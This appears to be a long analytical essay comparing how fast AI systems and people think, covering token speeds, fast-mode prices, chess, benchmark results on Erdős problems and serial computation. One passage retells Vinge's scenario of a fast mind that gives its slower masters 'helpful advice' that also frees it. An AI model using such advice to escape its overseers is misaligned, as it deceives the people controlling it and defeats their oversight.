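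The two Google models are also not limited to one token per forward pass. A diffusion language model starts with a text full of blanks and fills in many of them on each pass. If each pass fills in a tenth of the positions, a thousand-token text takes ten passes instead of the thousand that standard generation would need. Google promised only that Gemini Diffusion would perform like one of its least expensive models, so there is not yet evidence that diffusion can match the best ones.

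### The price of speed

Customers pay more per token for faster service, as these examples show:

| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 6 times | 6 times |

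Willison reported the Opus 4.6 price in February 2026, and *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* gives Anthropic's later price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the terms for Sol. For Astra, ITHome lists $300 per million output tokens, while *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a standard price of $50.

Anthropic has since extended the option to newer models. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists prices of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for Claude Fable 5.2, with no change in quality. It recommends standard speed for long tasks that the model does alone. Anthropic also tells developers that fast mode mainly speeds up output and does little to shorten the wait before the first token.

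According to Steinhardt's formula, an operator can make a model *k*² times faster by splitting the work among more chips, but total throughput falls by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 ordinary copies, so the same chips do a fifth as much work. If prices followed this formula, a model running 2.5 times faster would cost about 1.6 times as much per token, and one running 6 times faster about 2.4 times as much.

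Actual prices are higher, especially for Astra. The table is weak evidence about the underlying cost because prices also depend on hardware scarcity and what customers will pay. Anthropic cut its premium from six times to two times without changing the advertised speedup. OpenAI said in February that GPUs still provided the most cost-effective tokens for broad use, which suggests that most AI work will keep running at ordinary speeds for now.

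### Tokens, words and thoughts

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that four tokens make about three words, so multiplying tokens per second by 45 gives words per minute. The table compares several services with the upper ends of the ordinary human ranges, 200 words per minute for speech and 540 for reading:

| Service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Times speech | Times reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
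| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 370 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 2,400 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 300 | 13,500 | 68 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 33,750 | 169 | 63 |

The difference is large for long answers. A chain of a million tokens takes a little over five hours at 54 tokens per second and about 22 minutes at 750.

The conversion from tokens to words is approximate. Steinhardt suspects that two tokens per word may be more realistic, which would reduce Sol's top speed to 22,500 words per minute. Companies also change how their models divide text into tokens. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide* says that Opus 4.7 uses up to 35% more tokens than its predecessor for the same input. A model could therefore produce more tokens per second without producing more text per second.

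Word counts also don't measure thought in the same way for people and machines. Steinhardt cites a 2016 finding by Korba that people think in flashes of words at about 380 words per minute, but that writing out each flash in full sentences would bring the rate to about 4,200. Sol's top speed is 89 times the lower figure but only 8 times the higher one. Language models are wordy, so each of their words may express less thought than a person's. But some of what they write, such as code or an argument with references, would take a person much longer to produce than ordinary prose.

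A high token rate does not show that a model is thinking well. Steinhardt's tests included Pythia-70m, a tiny model that produced about 31,800 tokens per minute, roughly 65 times as many as GPT-4. On a difficult problem, most of those tokens would be useless. Token rates are most informative when the same model runs on different hardware, as Cerebras says is the case with Sol. The model then needs as many tokens as before, but each arrives sooner.

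### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023 Steinhardt predicted that language models in 2030 would produce words at about five times the speed of human thought. He gave even odds that the figure would fall between half human speed and 20 times human speed. He took human speed to be 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute. His colleague Lev McKinney measured the models of the day by timing them as they counted upwards. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens per minute, almost exactly human speed, and GPT-3.5 was about three times faster.

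Standard services have already passed Steinhardt's central estimate. Sol produces about 54 tokens per second, or 3,200 per minute, which is more than six times the benchmark, four years before the forecast's target date. The prediction could still turn out too high. Steinhardt was unsure whether hardware would improve faster than models grew, and Astra's lower speed shows that newer models do not always run faster.

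Steinhardt's range assumed that operators would run their chips for maximum throughput, so the Ultrafast services do not contradict it. They do bear on his claim that operators could reach 125 times human speed by accepting a fifth of the throughput. Astra has reached 36 times the benchmark and Sol 90 times, though Sol ran on wafer-sized chips, while his calculation relied on splitting the work among many GPUs. He also expected little practical benefit beyond about five times human speed, but OpenAI evidently thinks that some customers will pay for much higher speeds.

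Steinhardt warned against imagining such a system as a sped-up human, because it would fail at some tasks people find easy and do well at others they find hard. At 90 times human speed, an eight-hour day of thinking in words would take a little over five minutes, if the model could do the work.

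## Whether machines are fast only at arithmetic

Newspapers greeted the first computers as electronic super-brains that were "Faster than Einstein!" By the 1970s, theorists could explain why speed at sums had not made them so. In many reasoning problems, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a puzzle depends on which of 30 statements are true. There are 2^30 combinations, about a billion, and a machine that checks a billion a second finishes in about a second. With 60 statements, the same machine needs:

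2^60 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per second ≈ 1.15 billion seconds, or more than 36 years

A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more statements in the same time. People solve such problems by knowing which possibilities to ignore, and for decades nobody could program that skill well. The contrast between calculation and thought therefore has a real basis. Two well-known books helped to spread it, but the claims in both are too narrow to support the reassuring argument.

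### A thinking computer that adds slowly

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answers that perhaps it would not. A person's neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but the person can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Hofstadter expected an intelligent program to have the same limitation. Like a person, it would treat the number two as a concept with many associations, which would slow down its sums. Its makers could give it a pocket calculator, which would be reliable but mindless, and the intelligent part of the program would still be fallible.

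This is a prediction about how fast a thinking machine would add. The reassuring argument depends on how fast the machine would think, which the prediction does not estimate.

The other book is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its second edition (2003) says that although a computer is a million times faster than a brain in raw switching speed, the brain is "100,000 times faster at what it does", because all its neurons work at once, while most computers of the time had only one or a few processors. The first edition seems to have given a much larger figure, since Ling (1999) cites the book for an estimate that the brain was a billion times faster than the most powerful computers.

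The third edition (2010) drops the sentence. It puts the brain at 10^17 operations per second, a leading supercomputer at 10^15 and a personal computer at 10^10. Supercomputers had been improving about tenfold every five years, and at that rate would close the hundredfold gap in about ten years. Russell and Norvig now considered such comparisons uninformative, because even with unlimited computing capacity nobody would know how to match the brain's intelligence.

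All these figures count operations across the whole brain, so they measure throughput rather than how long a train of thought takes. They also depend on the computers available that year. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* traces comparisons of this kind back to a book by the computing pioneer John von Neumann. The article asks why brains are better at tasks such as lifting a cup of tea smoothly when computers have a huge lead in basic operations. But this is mostly a question about skill, since a machine may be quick at a task it does badly.

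### Chess without general intelligence

Hofstadter also speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might get bored and ask to discuss poetry. He was persuaded by Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion who had studied how experts play. Experts recognise the kind of position they are facing and the kind of strategy it calls for. Programs looked ahead through huge numbers of moves, and Hearst argued that without an expert's concepts they would never equal the best players.

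They did so anyway, mostly because computers became much faster in the 1980s and 1990s. After Deep Blue lost its first match against Garry Kasparov, the computer scientist Ernest Davis described in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* how little the program understood. It could only produce excellent moves, and could not explain what checkmate is or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find the program's weaknesses, but that a little more speed and tuning might soon make it unbeatable. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.

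Running a fixed procedure quickly was therefore enough to win at chess, which experts had thought required insight. Other tasks may be harder to solve this way, because chess has exact rules, a short list of legal moves and a clear result. But the example makes it risky to assume that fast calculation will never substitute for thought.

Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, and that the progress of AI terrified him. A program that composed in the style of Chopin had shaken him even more. He had a pianist play one of its mazurkas and a real Chopin mazurka at a leading music school, and many of the faculty mistook the program's piece for Chopin's. In 2023 he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He had come to believe that the human mind was less complex than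 he had imagined, and that AI might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. His separate speculation about adding has held up much better.

### The size of the lead

Ege Erdil puts numbers on the contrast in the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He measures the machine's lead in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. In 2024 he estimated that a person typing quickly wrote about one word a second and a language model about 20:

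log₁₀(20 ÷ 1) ≈ 1.3 orders of magnitude

For multiplying 32-bit integers, which have up to ten digits, he put the lead at ten orders of magnitude or more. That is easy to believe. According to *Blazing Speed*, an ordinary desktop computer with a 1.8-gigahertz processor multiplies a billion whole numbers a second. A person needs more than a second for each, so a second of the machine's work would take a person over 30 years. Two ten-digit numbers are harder still, because someone working by hand has to find 100 single-digit products and add them up. Allowing one second for each product gives:

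| Task | Machine | Person | Lead in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two ten-digit numbers | 1 nanosecond | at least 100 seconds | 11 |
| Multiplying two small numbers | 1 nanosecond | at least 1 second | 9 |
| Writing text, 2024 | 20 words per second | 1 word per second | 1.3 |
| Writing text, fastest OpenAI service of 2026 | 300 words per second | 1 word per second | 2.5 |

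The last row applies Erdil's conversion from tokens to words to GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed of 750 tokens per second.

Erdil attributes the difference between multiplying and writing to a trade-off between speed and generality. He adds that anyone who concludes from word counts that GPT-4 thinks faster than a person should also conclude that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

The trade-off is real among systems built at the same time, but over longer periods better hardware can more than make up for it. Sol is much more capable than the models of 2024, and its fastest service writes about 15 times faster than Erdil's estimate for them. Someone extrapolating from multiplication and the writing speeds of 2024 would have predicted a smaller lead for more general models.

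Writing speed is also a poor measure of reasoning. Another commenter calculates that 50 tokens per second is about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 an hour, easily 100 times what an average developer writes. But he says the models of the day could write little besides routine code, so most of that speed didn't help with difficult programs.

### Whether machines soon get faster at what they can do

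One reply to Erdil is that whenever AI has been able to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than people can. Computers were already much faster than people at arithmetic when they could do nothing else, and programs that write text or make pictures are also much faster than people, regardless of the quality of the results.

Erdil suspects that AI looks fast at every task it can do because of a selection effect. People announce that AI can do a task only when it beats the best humans at human speed, so slower successes don't get counted. When Go programs played like good amateurs, nobody announced that AI had mastered Go. One could have said that the programs were superhuman but very slow, since a program that searched every line of play would have beaten anyone if given an absurd amount of time and memory.

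Chess provides a clear case of a machine that was able but slow. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers had ratings of about 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, on which the difference *d* between two players predicts the weaker player's average score per game:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. For a program rated 2,450, *d* is 350 and *E* is about 0.12, so it would score roughly one point against him in every eight or nine games. Erdil argues that the same program would have been stronger than Deep Blue if it had been given far more time per move. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of its time added 50 points. It would need seven doublings, or 128 times as long, to match Kasparov, so a three-minute move would take more than six hours. Deep Blue got its speed from a supercomputer instead, and its victory over Kasparov became the milestone for computer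 chess.

The slow stage ended, and by 2024 chess and Go programs were superhuman at every time limit, except possibly in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move. One commenter under Erdil's post thinks this pattern is almost automatic, because for decades computers sped up so much that anything a machine could do slowly twenty years ago became fast if people waited. Erdil partly agrees. He thinks the computation AI needs to compete with the best people falls steeply, so systems go from much slower than people to much faster in a short time. Such a system would overtake people whatever the cause of its speed, but Erdil attributes the change to cheaper computation and better software, not to any special advantage in serial speed.

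A narrower version of the reply holds that whenever a system that learns from data reaches human level at a task, it can also do the task significantly faster. This version excludes Deep Blue, which did not learn from data. One commenter could think of no counterexample. Robots are usually slower than people at everyday physical tasks, but they are usually worse at them too. Another commenter mentioned Waymo's self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than people in some conditions. Traffic sets the pace of driving, so the cars' record doesn't show whether their software could drive at a pace too fast for human thinking. Testing that would require speeding up a simulated road until the software failed.

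Correspondence chess caused the sharpest disagreement. One commenter said that more time for both sides used to help the human more. The information theorist Claude Shannon distinguished programs that examine every move from those that examine only the promising ones. People search in the second way, slowly but selectively, so with days to think they could follow the important lines much deeper than a program that tried everything. A 1997 personal computer might also have had only 16 megabytes of memory, and more time is useless once the memory is full. In 2024, some chess enthusiasts still thought that correspondence experts using engines would beat an engine playing alone, although nobody had tested this properly.

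Erdil and the commenter can both be right, because Erdil gives extra time only to the program and the commenter gives it to both players. Erdil's method is better for finding out which player is faster, because it compares how long each takes to reach the same quality of play. The commenter's point still matters because, if people gain more from extra time than machines do, a machine that wins on five-minute problems may lose on problems that take a year.

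### Why language models slip at sums

A commenter under Erdil's post points out that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on a great deal of arithmetic and still could not do it reliably. The chip running it did trillions of multiplications a second. Later models make fewer mistakes but can still get long calculations wrong, for much the reason Hofstadter gave. The model cannot directly put the numbers from a question into the chip's multipliers. It produces the answer as text, one token at a time.

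Writing the answer from left to right makes this harder:

333,333,333 × 3 = 999,999,999

333,333,334 × 3 = 1,000,000,002

The two questions differ only in one final digit, but their answers differ in every digit and in length. If the model answers immediately, it has to choose the first digit in a single forward pass, before writing down any of the working that digit depends on. A forward pass has a fixed number of serial steps, while the amount of carrying grows with the length of the numbers.

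The model can instead write out the working, as a pupil would. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products. If the model spends five tokens on each, including the additions, it writes 500 tokens, which takes ten seconds at 50 tokens per second. A processor does the same multiplication in about a nanosecond, so the model is about ten billion times slower than the hardware it runs on. Small errors also accumulate. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 500 are right is:

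0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

A calculator program solves both problems. The model writes the multiplication in perhaps 20 tokens, which takes 0.4 seconds, and the program returns an exact answer almost at once. A person can use a calculator too, and a skilled typist would need about two seconds to enter the digits. When both use calculators, the model is only about five times as fast at multiplication.

The lead of ten or more orders of magnitude therefore belongs to the chip, and anyone with a calculator shares most of it. A language model writes out sums in the same way and at the same rate as it writes out arguments. It is therefore misleading to compare a chip's speed at multiplication with a language model's speed at reasoning, as if a single system were fast at one and slow at the other.

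### Open problems in mathematics

In 2024 a commenter on Erdil's post predicted that if future systems searched for better answers, they might again become slower than people on hard tasks while staying faster on easy ones, as old chess programs had been. Some systems now reason for hours, so this prediction can be tested. Open problems in mathematics are a good test because no one knows how to solve them, but a proposed proof can often be checked.

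The selection effect also applies to OpenAI's October results, because the average of three hours per result covers only the successes. If all of the roughly 4,000 attempts used as much computation as the successful ones, the total for each of the 372 claimed results was:

4,000 ÷ 372 × 3 hours ≈ 32 hours

The failed attempts may have used more, since a model could stop early once it had a proof. Still, 32 hours is less than an ordinary working week, and research mathematicians often spend months on a single problem. Nobody recorded how long people had spent on these problems, so a reliable ratio can't be calculated. People had probably spent years on some, while others may have stayed open because few people had tried them.

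GPT-6 Astra did less well on Epoch AI's Erdős test, solving only two of the 68 conjectures. If it worked like a mathematician sped up a hundred times, the 72-hour limit would have given it the equivalent of 300 days of continuous thought on each conjecture. Its $300 budget probably ran out sooner, since at Astra's standard price that buys about six million tokens, which take roughly 33 hours to write one after another. That would still be equivalent to well over 100 days for the sped-up mathematician. Even that much time would not have been enough for most of the conjectures, although human mathematicians had also failed to solve them.

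The successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that machines are fast only at fixed procedures. A system that finds a new proof has had to choose what to try, even if it chose by making many attempts. The failures are evidence of limited ability, but they do not show how quickly a more able system would work. Results in mathematics may also overstate how well machines do at other open-ended work, because a wrong proof is usually easier to detect than a bad business plan or a misleading experiment.

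### What would have to keep reasoning slow

Machines already complete each step of a chain of reasoning quickly, so a machine would reason no faster than a person only if it needed far more steps. At its top speed, Sol could write 89 times as many words as a person and still finish at the same time, based on the lower estimate of how fast people think in words.

Present models may well be that wasteful on difficult problems, where they pursue many dead ends. But this depends on how people currently build and train them. The chess programs of 1997 also wasted most of their effort, and later programs played better in much less time. The reassuring argument will hold permanently only if something prevents reasoning models from improving in the same way.

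Exponential growth in the number of possibilities is an obstacle for machines, but it affects people as well. People cope by ignoring most possibilities, and no one has shown that this skill works only at the speed of neurons. Larger models also need more computation for each token, but this slows them by a factor that faster hardware can offset. No one has shown that either obstacle cancels the machine's speed advantage. Even the smallest advantage in the comparison, 1.3 orders of magnitude (about 20 times), would let a machine of equal skill do a month's thinking in a day and a half.

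Erdil himself does not draw the reassuring conclusion, and he would probably agree that, for any task, some AI system will eventually be 10 to 100 times faster than people if it can use unlimited computation. One of his critics imagines an AI that founds a company as well as the best human founder could working remotely, and does each part of the job 10 to 100 times faster. Its work would include looking up tax law, drafting job advertisements, comparing offices, redesigning the product after early feedback, and deciding what to do next. The critic excludes time spent waiting for other people and thinks such an AI could be decades away. Erdil finds claims of this kind too vague to assess properly.

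## What more speed can and cannot do for capability

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. At 10,000 times normal speed, the dog would live through a thousand years in about five weeks. Vinge evidently expects the answer to be no. He calls a human-equivalent mind on faster hardware "weak superhumanity", which matches Bostrom's speed superintelligence. He finds it hard to describe "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, but thinks the difference would be profound.

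Speed alone gives a mind more thoughts of the kind it can already have. Vinge adds that the result for the dog might change if somebody cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up.

That can still be a lot. Vinge also imagines a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that over some years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also set the prisoner free. Each of those years would last about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner succeeds because a person, unlike a dog, can already plan an escape and only needs time to do it.

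Human prehistory may be a case of capable minds that had plenty of time and did little with it. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that people could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years while almost nothing changed. He blames cultures that trained children to be unable to depart from custom. He offers little direct evidence about prehistoric upbringing, and small populations may explain some of the delay. But if he is even partly right, a fast mind that never questions its methods could also spend a very long time repeating them.

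### Whether minds differ only in speed and memory

Deutsch agrees with Vinge that other animals lack something speed would not supply. They disagree about what lies above people. Vinge expects another gap like the one between dogs and humans, while Deutsch argues that no such gap can exist:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of elementary operations can reproduce the computations of any other.
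3. Human brains have such a set, so they can think anything a machine can, given enough time and memory.
4. Technology can supply the time and the memory.

Deutsch also argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that if people could never understand something for a reason other than speed or memory, the world would not be explicable, and that believing in an inexplicable world is like believing in the supernatural. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes this argument at length.

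Yudkowsky gives a counterexample in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Imagine someone who cannot learn linear algebra but has endless time, patience and paper tape. This person could follow rules to simulate a computer that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann. The tape would eventually contain von Neumann's answers, but the person would understand linear algebra no better. Yudkowsky thinks even an immortal mouse could be universal in this sense. Being able to carry out every step of a computation is therefore not enough to understand it.

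Some readers in the online discussion reply that Deutsch means more by explaining than just computing. That may defend his view against the example, but it weakens the argument for that view, because the theorem that one computer can imitate another covers only computation. If explaining is something more, the theorem cannot show that people can explain everything. One reader points out that if there were ideas no person could think of, people would have trouble noticing them.

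Deutsch has also answered the objection that many people fail at ordinary tasks. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if 24% of the population cannot do something, the cause must be their software, meaning what they have learned, and not their hardware. This would explain why some people cannot learn linear algebra. But it also means that two minds with equal speed and memory can differ for a lifetime in what they can do, because one has better software. A machine could have the same advantage over people.

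Even if Deutsch is right in principle, people may not catch up in time. If a machine thinks for one day at 10,000 times human speed, a person would need more than 27 years to follow the same reasoning. Deutsch predicts that technology will remove this difference by speeding up human thought too, as writing and counting aids have always done. But those aids extend memory and take over fixed procedures, and no existing device makes a person's own reasoning run thousands of times faster.

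### Checking and retrying

A mind that runs faster can use the extra time to look further ahead, check its work and start again after a mistake. Suppose a system makes an error at 1% of its steps and has to get 100 steps right in a row:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

It finishes the task correctly 37% of the time. If it runs ten times faster and changes nothing else, it still succeeds 37% of the time and simply finds out sooner. To do better, it has to spend some of the time it saved on detecting and correcting errors:

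| Method | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, any speed | 37% | 0.004% |
| Ten attempts and a reliable test of the result | 99% | 0.04% |
| One attempt, with a check after each step that catches 90% of errors | 90% | 37% |

Repeating the whole task works well for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps, the system would need about 23,000 attempts on average to succeed once, so catching errors as they happen works much better. If each check takes as long as the step it examines, checking roughly doubles the work. A system running ten times faster could check every step and still finish in about a fifth of the time the original system takes.

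The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If the system misunderstands the task, it may make the same mistake on every attempt, and its own checks may miss it every time. Ten attempts are also of little use if nobody can tell which is right. The system could choose the answer that comes up most often, but this fails when the most common answer is wrong.

Many important jobs seem to lack good tests of this kind. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants were among those who became skilled, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists were among those who performed badly. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but an intelligence analyst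 may never find out. A faster analyst would make more judgements per day but get no more information about which were wrong.

Better methods can help where speed does not. The same article describes a forecasting contest in which the best participants, working at ordinary human speed and mostly without special expertise, predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as the others did 100 days ahead. One of their main techniques was to break a question into the separate things that would have to happen. A person who thought faster but didn't do this might gain much less.

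### How much quality a doubling of time buys

Board games give the clearest measure of how much extra thinking time improves performance, because a program can play a copy of itself that has more time. Chess programmers usually put the gain at 50 to 70 rating points for each doubling of thinking time, with smaller gains when both sides already have a long time to think. Ten times the speed is 3.3 doublings, or about 200 points at 60 points each. A program with that advantage would score about 76% against its slower copy.

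That is a large advantage between equals, but it does not make up for a large difference in skill. A program 700 points behind would need more than 3,000 times as long per move to catch up at the same rate, and probably longer because the gains shrink as the time increases. Knowledge can matter far more than search speed. Yudkowsky notes that Kasparov considered about two moves a second and was still competitive with Deep Blue, which considered at least a hundred million.

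Extra time helps a program more if the program uses it well. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compares DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero with and without the ability to search through possible continuations. Its neural network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves immediately and 5,185 when it could search. The network suggested promising moves and evaluated the resulting positions, so the program did not waste time on poor ones.

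Language models also gain from longer reasoning, although the gains can stop quickly. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on 1,000 worked problems, then made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its text whenever it was about to finish. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 50% to 57%, then levelled off after about six additions. Further additions tended to send it into loops. The examination has only 30 problems, so the gain was about two problems. Newer models can use much longer reasoning, and the point where this model stopped improving is weak evidence of where they will stop.

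Yudkowsky describes a general argument for expecting diminishing returns. When the number of possibilities grows exponentially, steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. Chess fits this pattern, since each doubling of computing power brings the same gain in playing strength. Yudkowsky doubts that the pattern holds for intelligence in general, because human evolution did not take longer and longer to produce similar gains in ability. That comparison depends heavily on which fossils mark the stages, and he admits that his short version is greatly oversimplified.

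Some questions also have limits on how well they can be answered, however much thinking goes into them. A weather forecast starts from a limited number of measurements, and small errors in them grow until the forecast is useless. Forecasting further ahead may require exponentially more measurements as well as more computation. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that there are such limits but points out that people may be far from reaching them. The success of the best forecasters supports this for events some months ahead.

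### Experiments that separate speed from skill

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts in *RE-Bench* (2024). The benchmark has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. METR gave both sides the same computers and the same total time:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
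| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts. This speed mattered a great deal when both had two hours, partly because a person needs much of that time to understand the task. With more time, the experts kept improving their solutions, while the agents gained less from each additional hour. The models date from 2024, so eight hours is no longer a good estimate of when people overtake machines. But the experiment shows that a faster worker can lead on short tasks and still fall behind on long ones.

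DeepMind tried to rule out speed as an explanation for the success of AlphaStar, its program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players five games to nil each. It performed fewer actions per minute than they did on average, but critics pointed out that during battles, when speed mattered most, it issued short bursts of commands too fast and precise for any person to match.

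DeepMind then consulted professional players and tightened the limits. The later version could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds (264 per minute), had to view the map through a camera as people do, and acted only after a delay. Under these limits it ranked above 99.8% of active human players, which is good evidence that most of its strength did not depend on superhuman speed. The limits still only approximated human play, because the program could make every action precise, while people waste many of theirs.

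Epoch AI's test of five models on 68 Erdős conjectures shows more directly where additional time helps. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none. OpenAI offers one of those four, GPT-5.6 Sol, at more than twice Astra's top speed, but running Sol that fast would only have used up its $300 budget sooner.

Astra actually had more than $300 to spend, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and Epoch AI calculated its spending at Sol's lower rates. Its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch corrected for this by not counting a third conjecture, which Astra disproved for $405. The larger budget makes Astra's failures on the other 65 more informative.

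Epoch then let Astra try again, often with more money:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 | 5–19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 | 8–17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time, so a faster version would only have solved them sooner. Retrying is useful on Problems 548 and 571. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success, and ten give 98%. A machine ten times faster could make those ten attempts one after another in the time the slower machine takes to make one.

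Speed would have helped much less on the other 56 problems. All 172 attempts at them failed, so the average chance of success per attempt is probably below 2%. Even at 1.7%, Astra would need about 40 attempts at a problem to have a 50% chance of solving it. The true chance may be far lower for many of these problems, and may be zero for some.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five, or about 0.9 problems per doubling of spending. At Astra's actual prices, the first run cost about $37,000 and solved three problems, which gives about 0.8 per doubling. Both figures are rough because Epoch varied the budgets and the software between attempts.

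Other solvers did better within weeks. Astra's attempts account for only five of the 17 problems that Epoch AI lists as solved by 29 October. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's October results probably has more mathematical skill than Astra. OpenAI may also have spent more on each problem, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from skill and how much from spending.

The test may also understate what speed can do, because each proof has to be in Lean. An earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof used. If each line took ten tokens, a single model would need about 62 hours to write the Lean version at 54 tokens per second and less than four and a half hours at 750. A model that had found the right idea could easily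 run out of money or time before finishing the Lean proof.

### Problems that need steps in sequence

An operator who wants more thinking from the same model can run it faster or run more copies. Copies work well for retrying a whole problem, because the attempts don't depend on each other. On other problems, only running the model faster helps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Solvers can fill many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each square may depend on the one before it, so additional solvers have to wait.

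Complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, makes this precise by imagining a circuit that solves the problem. The circuit's width is the number of simple operations it does side by side, and its depth is the number that must follow one another. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if, for inputs of size *n*, some circuit can solve it with:

- width that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*
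- depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*

For an input of a million symbols, log₂ *n* is about 20, so a circuit of depth (log₂ *n*)² takes about 400 steps. Enough processors working in parallel could solve such a problem very quickly. An inherently serial problem has no circuit this shallow, unless the circuit is impractically wide. Most theorists believe that some problems that one processor can solve efficiently are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

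Rule 110 is a simple example. It starts with a row of cells that are each on or off, and eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. A computer can work out a whole row at once, but no known general shortcut finds a cell in the millionth row without working through the rows before it. A machine with ten times the serial speed finishes in a tenth of the time, but using ten machines doesn't help once one of them can handle a whole row. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting the motion of many colliding objects, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial in general.

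This matters for language models because a single forward pass has the same depth however hard the question is. Writing out the reasoning adds depth. With 200 multiplications in sequence per token, a chain of a million tokens contains 200 million serial steps. At 5 milliseconds per step, a brain would need about 11.6 days for that many, while Sol's fastest service would take 22 minutes. The brain's steps and Sol's are of different kinds, so this comparison doesn't measure how much better Sol thinks. But machines can already complete much longer chains of dependent steps than people can in the same time.

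Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that language models learn both quick shortcuts and slower, more general methods. With too little time to reason, a model uses the shortcuts, which often fail on unfamiliar problems. In these cases, additional serial steps do change what the model can do, because they let it use the general methods it has already learned.

Some ways of making a model faster sacrifice this depth. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a fixed-depth network cannot solve inherently serial problems in general, even with unlimited refinement steps. If the proof extends to language models such as Gemini Diffusion, they may be fast because they skip the sequential steps that hard problems need. A model that completed one block of text before starting the next would regain some depth.

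Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. It concerns the hardest cases of each problem, and the cases people meet in practice may be easier to divide. An approximate answer may also need much less depth than an exact one. For problems that take an exponential amount of work to solve, the total amount of work matters more than how much of it must be done in sequence. Trying every combination in the puzzle with 60 true-or-false statements would take one machine more than 36 years, but it would take a million machines about 19 minutes.

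The value of ten copies compared with ten times the speed therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Ten copies | Ten times the serial speed |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand separate easy puzzles | Ten times sooner | Ten times sooner |
| Trying every combination of 60 statements | Ten times sooner | Ten times sooner |
| Computing Rule 110, one whole row at a time | No sooner | Ten times sooner |
| A problem beyond the system's ability | Never | Never |

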